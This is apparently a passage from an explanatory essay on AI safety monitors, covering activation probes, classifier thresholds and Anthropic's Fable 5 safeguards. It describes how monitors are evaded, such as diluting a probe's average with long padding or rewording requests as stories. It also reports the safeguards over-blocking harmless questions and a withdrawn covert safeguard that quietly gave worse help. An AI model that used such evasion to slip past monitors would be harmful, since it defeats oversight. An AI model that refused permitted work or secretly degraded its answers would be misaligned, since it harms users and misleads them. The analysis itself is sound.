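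The theorem proves that a model of this sort exists, not that any company's model is one. Ball and colleagues argue that existence is enough for their purpose, since an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing the model needs the filter to work on every model. They conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. This is a good argument about auditors, but a critic who wanted to use the theorem to show a developer's ignorance would also have to show that the developer's model is of the vulnerable kind and that the developer didn't know it.

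It also doesn't rule out a monitor that reads activations, because such a monitor has access to work that the model has already done.

### The arithmetic of a probe

Zou and colleagues compared their circuit breaker with probes trained on the same two collections of text. The probes stopped an answer if they classified any single token as harmful, with the threshold set so that they blocked about as many harmless requests as the circuit breaker did. Across five tests, Llama-3 answered 32.6% of harmful requests without protection, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with the circuit breaker. The probes only read the activations, yet they achieved most of the reduction that the circuit breaker achieved by changing them. However, the probes had an easier test because the attackers did not know about them.

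A linear probe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations, averages the sums over the tokens and adds a constant. Suppose a model has two activations per token, and the probe has weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1. Three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1) give sums of 2, 5 and −1, which average 2. Adding the constant gives 1, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the system would intervene.

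A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, which is still very little computation compared with the model's own. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer does 4,096 multiplications per token. The model itself does roughly one for each of its 8 billion weights, or about two million times as many. A language model that monitors the text by reading it has to do roughly that much computation again. Kramár and colleagues report that their Gemini probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model.

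Getting activations out of a live service can be harder than training the probe. The software that runs a chatbot processes tokens from many users together and regroups them at every step, so a monitor must match the activations to the right user. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) presents a free tool for this and notes that the usual research libraries were not built for it. A developer may therefore have a probe that works well in the laboratory but no way to run it on real traffic.

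### Why long prompts defeat a simple probe

Averaging a probe's scores over every token can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens scores 4 and each harmless token scores −2. With 10 harmless tokens in the prompt, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless computer code, the average falls to almost exactly −2, and the probe misses the request. This is a practical problem because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

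Using the highest score instead of the average fixes the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues tested several compromises between the two methods on requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in very long prompts.

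| Monitor | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Probe using the best window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

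The window probe averages the scores within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so one stray token can't set it off alone. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. When trained on long prompts, it did slightly better than the window probe, but that training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The last column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because nearly all users are harmless. Sahami and colleagues were reluctant to block honest mail for the same reason.

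By this measure, the best probes performed almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost. All the monitors were weak against an attacker who adapts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the harmful requests as stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write programs and improve them by trial and error, design a probe. Starting from an attention probe, it produced a design with a weighted error of 2.5%, about as good as the researchers' own. AlphaEvolve did this using error rates, without a theory of how Gemini represents hacking, so a company that runs a good probe may not have such a theory either.

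### From text classifiers to probes

Anthropic used text classifiers before it used probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained to read a user's prompt and the model's answer. Language models wrote the training examples to fit a "constitution", a list of what is allowed and what is not. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts against an early version, testers found no single jailbreak that worked on most of the forbidden questions. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over the model alone, but it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

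*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which combines text classifiers with linear probes of the model's activations. Classifiers that need little compute screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to those that need more. The system used a fortieth of the compute that a single large classifier would need to check every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's researchers already knew how to train a capable text classifier, and they turned to activations largely because these reduced the compute needed for checking. Saving compute can evidently be a reason to adopt a deeper control as well as a reason to avoid one.

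Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried to do without the compute-heavy second stage. They work at Reflection AI, which makes a large model called Beam. Their probe has about 350,000 weights of its own and a memory that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

Earlier researchers often gave a whole conversation one label, which makes it hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from the polite refusal that follows. Alfano and colleagues instead had a language model divide each conversation into chunks and label each one, and they trained the probe on more than a million chunks. The probe's score should rise during the harmful request, fall if Beam refuses and rise again if Beam later gives in.

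The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. They also replayed attacks that testers had devised against Beam, and estimated that the probe would reduce the share that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%. As in the tests of Zou and colleagues' probes, the attackers had not been trying to fool the monitor. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once.

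A 5% false-positive rate would still produce many false alarms on live traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the probe catches 93% of those and flags 5% of the rest. It then raises 93 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. Ordinary conversations should trigger it less often than the difficult ones in the test, but a company that blocked users based on the probe alone would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more attacks. This is a good reason to follow a probe with a slower, more careful check, as Google and Anthropic do.

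### How far interpretability has come

Building these monitors did not require a full account of how a model works. Anthropic's interpretability team has spent years looking for one, but in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that it has proved difficult to reach. The team now prioritises safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text, and tools that do this already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

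Critics who say that Anthropic doesn't fully understand its own models are therefore right, according to the people best placed to know. No other developer has published a complete account of how a large model works either. But Anthropic deployed activation-based monitors without such an account, and it would lack one whether or not it also kept a list of forbidden words.

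## Anthropic in 2026: a word list in Claude Code and the Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic kept a word list in Claude Code, its coding assistant, in 2026, but did not block prompts that contained the listed words. On 31 March the company accidentally released about 512,000 lines of the assistant's source code. Kim (2026) explains in *The Claude Code Source Leak* that the installation package contained a file with the full, readable source, which many people copied before it disappeared. Developers who read the code found that Claude Code checks prompts for swearing, insults and complaints such as "this sucks" and "so frustrating". When it finds one, it appears to log that the user was unhappy.

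### Counting swear words

The check uses regular expressions, a decades-old way to describe text patterns for a computer to match. Kim, an independent developer, called it "peak irony" that a company selling language models would judge its users' mood this way. But he defended the choice in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. He argued that matching patterns costs practically nothing, while having a language model read every prompt would be expensive for a tool used worldwide. He also said the result doesn't affect Claude's answers and only shows Anthropic whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine, so this account of the purpose comes from an outsider who had read the code.

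A crude list is good enough to track a trend in frustration because, unlike a filter that blocks people, it doesn't have to be right about each person. Suppose 5% of prompts come from frustrated users, and the list catches 40% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 2.95% of all prompts. If a bad release doubled the share of prompts from frustrated users to 10%, the list would flag 4.9%. Anthropic would see the jump clearly, even though the list would still miss most of the prompts from frustrated users.

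The list is therefore almost no evidence of how well Anthropic understands its models. The company has a large interpretability team and was putting activation probes into production at around the same time. In June it used emotion probes to study how a new model reacted to questions about its own circumstances. It could probably have trained a probe to detect annoyed users, but it had little reason to. A company would count swear words with a pattern match whether it understood its models well or poorly, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

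Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a more useful question in Scientific American: what a company does with such a signal once it has it. The leaked code showed what Claude Code recorded on a user's computer, but not everything Anthropic might later do with the record.

### "What is protein?"

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time the most capable model it had made generally available. The same weights run as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners. Unlike Mythos, Fable has safeguards that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a safeguard triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older, weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this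 happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Some of those requests were harmless. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch and got the weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports a complaint from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

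A control triggered by a question about protein looks a lot like a word list that includes "protein". That month, a pseudonymous tester gathered more systematic evidence in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, giving Fable and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
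|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch, although the tester called the biology results a "mis-fire". Oddly, virology questions got through more often than school biology questions, even though virology is the more dangerous subject. But with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

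### Trained classifiers and a wide margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cybersecurity safeguard that works very differently from a word list. Anthropic modelled it on its constitutional classifiers, with a probe that screens all traffic and a trained classifier that checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then kept adding attacks that its automated testers invented. Critics had mocked Anthropic for its regular expressions in March, but in June it was running one of the deeper available controls on every Fable request.

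People still had to write down what the classifiers should catch. Anthropic later published four categories for cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards should block "prohibited" uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do for good reasons. They should allow many "low-risk" requests, such as searching for flaws that other models can already find, and nearly all "benign" ones, such as debugging. In practice, Anthropic deliberately blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones as what it calls a safety margin.

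The margin amounts to a choice of threshold. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and 100 of 100,000 requests really are harmful. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Block if the score is at least | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
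| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 740 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 700 more harmless ones. By the rule from spam filtering, 0.2 is the right threshold if missing a harmful request is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and 0.01 is right if it is 99 times as bad. The classifier and its developer's understanding of the model are the same at every threshold. A user blocked at 0.01 will find the control stupid, even though the same classifier may have seemed sensible at a higher threshold.

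A low threshold also helps against jailbreaks. If a clever wording lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.6 to 0.1, the request gets past a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.01. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before, but it still preferred a blunt classifier to a late release. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

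### Two rounds of retraining

Anthropic soon had to change the classifiers twice, in opposite directions. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the technique had mostly elicited output within the safety margin. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

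In August, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

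That is a big improvement for users, but the 85% doesn't measure how much better the classifier became. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts blocked requests from 839 to 130, or about 85%, without any retraining, but it also lets nine more harmful requests through. Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that the classifier would still "generally" catch harmful content. The announcement doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, which readers would need to distinguish better classification from a looser threshold.

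### Testing from the outside

Fable had no simple word list for biology, and an outsider could have tried to find this out in June by testing pairs of harmless sentences that differ in one suspect word, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" and "How do I close a frozen program?" If the system blocks only the first, the word affects its decision.

A plain word list blocks every sentence that contains a listed word, so if one harmless sentence containing "kill" gets through, no plain list with "kill" on it was in use at that moment. But no number of blocked sentences can prove that a list exists, because trained controls can also learn to react to single words.

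*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weights classifier, calls this the "keyword-shortcut". If every training example that mentions chlorine gas is labeled "unsafe", a classifier can score well by reacting to the words "chlorine gas", and it will then block chemistry teachers and journalists. HaloGuard's training data contains matched harmless and harmful prompts, including 1,260 examples built around violent keywords, so that a keyword alone would not predict the label.

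Controls inside a model can also react to keywords. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with an internal "safety bit", a switch that its later layers use to determine whether to answer or refuse. On XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones written to sound unsafe, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. It refused harmless programming questions because they contained "kill". Someone who saw only its answers would very likely have guessed that it used a word list.

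Rewording a blocked request also can't reliably show whether a word list blocked it, because trained refusals can disappear after a change of wording too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that during safety training, models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests. One such trigger was a request to explain how to get documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". The less the researchers' rewordings resembled the harmful training examples, the less often the model refused.

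With those cautions, the exam questions are evidence against a plain word list. Fable's safeguards blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases can coexist in a chemical mixture. Neither question would probably need a suspect word, unless one of the answer options contained it. The safeguards allowed all 15 questions on computer security, a subject in which words like "attack" are difficult to avoid. This looks like a classifier that classifies school-level questions as biology and allows abstract discussion of hacking, which fits Anthropic's description.

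Famulare's "hello!" is even harder to explain with a list, since nobody would put "hello" on one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* offers a possible reason: the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Famulare reported that no files or project code were involved, but he didn't mention memory. A disease modeller's stored notes may have triggered a biology classifier, though this is a guess. For a later model, Opus 5, Anthropic describes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", so two people could send identical text and get different results, which a tester who varied only the wording would miss.

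Outsiders also have to study filters that can change between tests. When Understanding AI's reporter retried the question about protein soon afterwards, Fable answered it normally, and no one could tell from the answer whether Anthropic had removed a word, raised a threshold or retrained a classifier. Large tests can be expensive too. Since at least September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude starts to answer, including those stopped by the biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The same charges apply to a researcher who, like an attacker, sends hundreds of nearly identical sentences to find out how a filter works.

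Outsiders can learn which stage blocked a request, where the threshold lies, whether a word list runs alongside the classifiers, and why the company chose this design only from the company or its source code. A packaging mistake revealed how Claude Code detects swear words. For Fable, the evidence is Anthropic's own description and published research on the kind of system it describes. This is good evidence that trained classifiers do most of the filtering, but it doesn't rule out a short word list.

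### A safeguard that users could not see

None of these experiments would have worked on one of Fable's original safeguards, because it left no visible sign that it had acted. It covered requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Fable would quietly give less effective help instead of switching to another model. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors to the activations, and fine-tuning a small set of weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

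That list of methods suggests that developers don't always use the deepest control they can operate. Within three months, Anthropic had counted swear words with regular expressions and prepared to steer a model's activations, evidently choosing each tool to suit the job.

The secrecy angered researchers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity.

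*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. With a visible notice, an attacker can learn whether each wording is blocked, much as spammers could with a copy of SpamAssassin in 2003. If the developer blocks little beyond the forbidden requests, the attacker soon finds a similar wording that gets through, so the developer has to block a wide range of similar requests too. An attacker who can't tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary weak one learns much less from each attempt. But innocent users can't tell either, so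 they don't know there is a block to appeal. Very few people outside Anthropic could have checked whether the false positives really were rare.

In the same announcement, preserved in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards are easier to get around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Some of the clumsy blocking that users saw after mid-June may therefore have resulted from Anthropic being more honest with them.

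### Is over-blocking a failure of control?

Critics can drop the claim about word lists and still argue that a company in control of its model would not need to block questions about protein. This argument is stronger because it is based on what the safeguards did to users, not on a guess about how they worked.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw Fable refuse nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity, two subjects that its safeguards covered. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable with help from Opus 4.8 scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, which put Fable in 94th place. Independent testers struggled to measure Fable because some of the answers under its name came from another model. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards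 were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic accepts much of this, explaining in its system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The company faced that choice only because it could not yet build a classifier that was both hard to fool and able to tell a biology pupil from a weapons developer. A better classifier would have needed a smaller margin. If control means reliably getting the behaviour it wanted and no more, Anthropic's control over Fable was poor in June, at least in biology.

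It is less clear that deeper intervention in the model would have helped. Fable and Mythos share their weights, and Anthropic wanted vetted biologists and security teams to have abilities that it withheld from everyone else. If it had erased the dangerous knowledge from the weights, it would have had to train and maintain a second model for those customers. Separate classifiers let it offer the same model with different restrictions for each group and revise those restrictions within weeks. Anthropic notes that researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from a toxic component of snake venom. Even a complete map of Fable's internals would not have settled whether a question about snake venom came from a poisoner or a drug developer, because both might ask exactly the same question, and the model would then compute the same activations.

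Anthropic seems to have reduced the over-blocking in later releases but not ended it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which also has a probe reading its activations on every request, falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin. The company reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than Opus 5.
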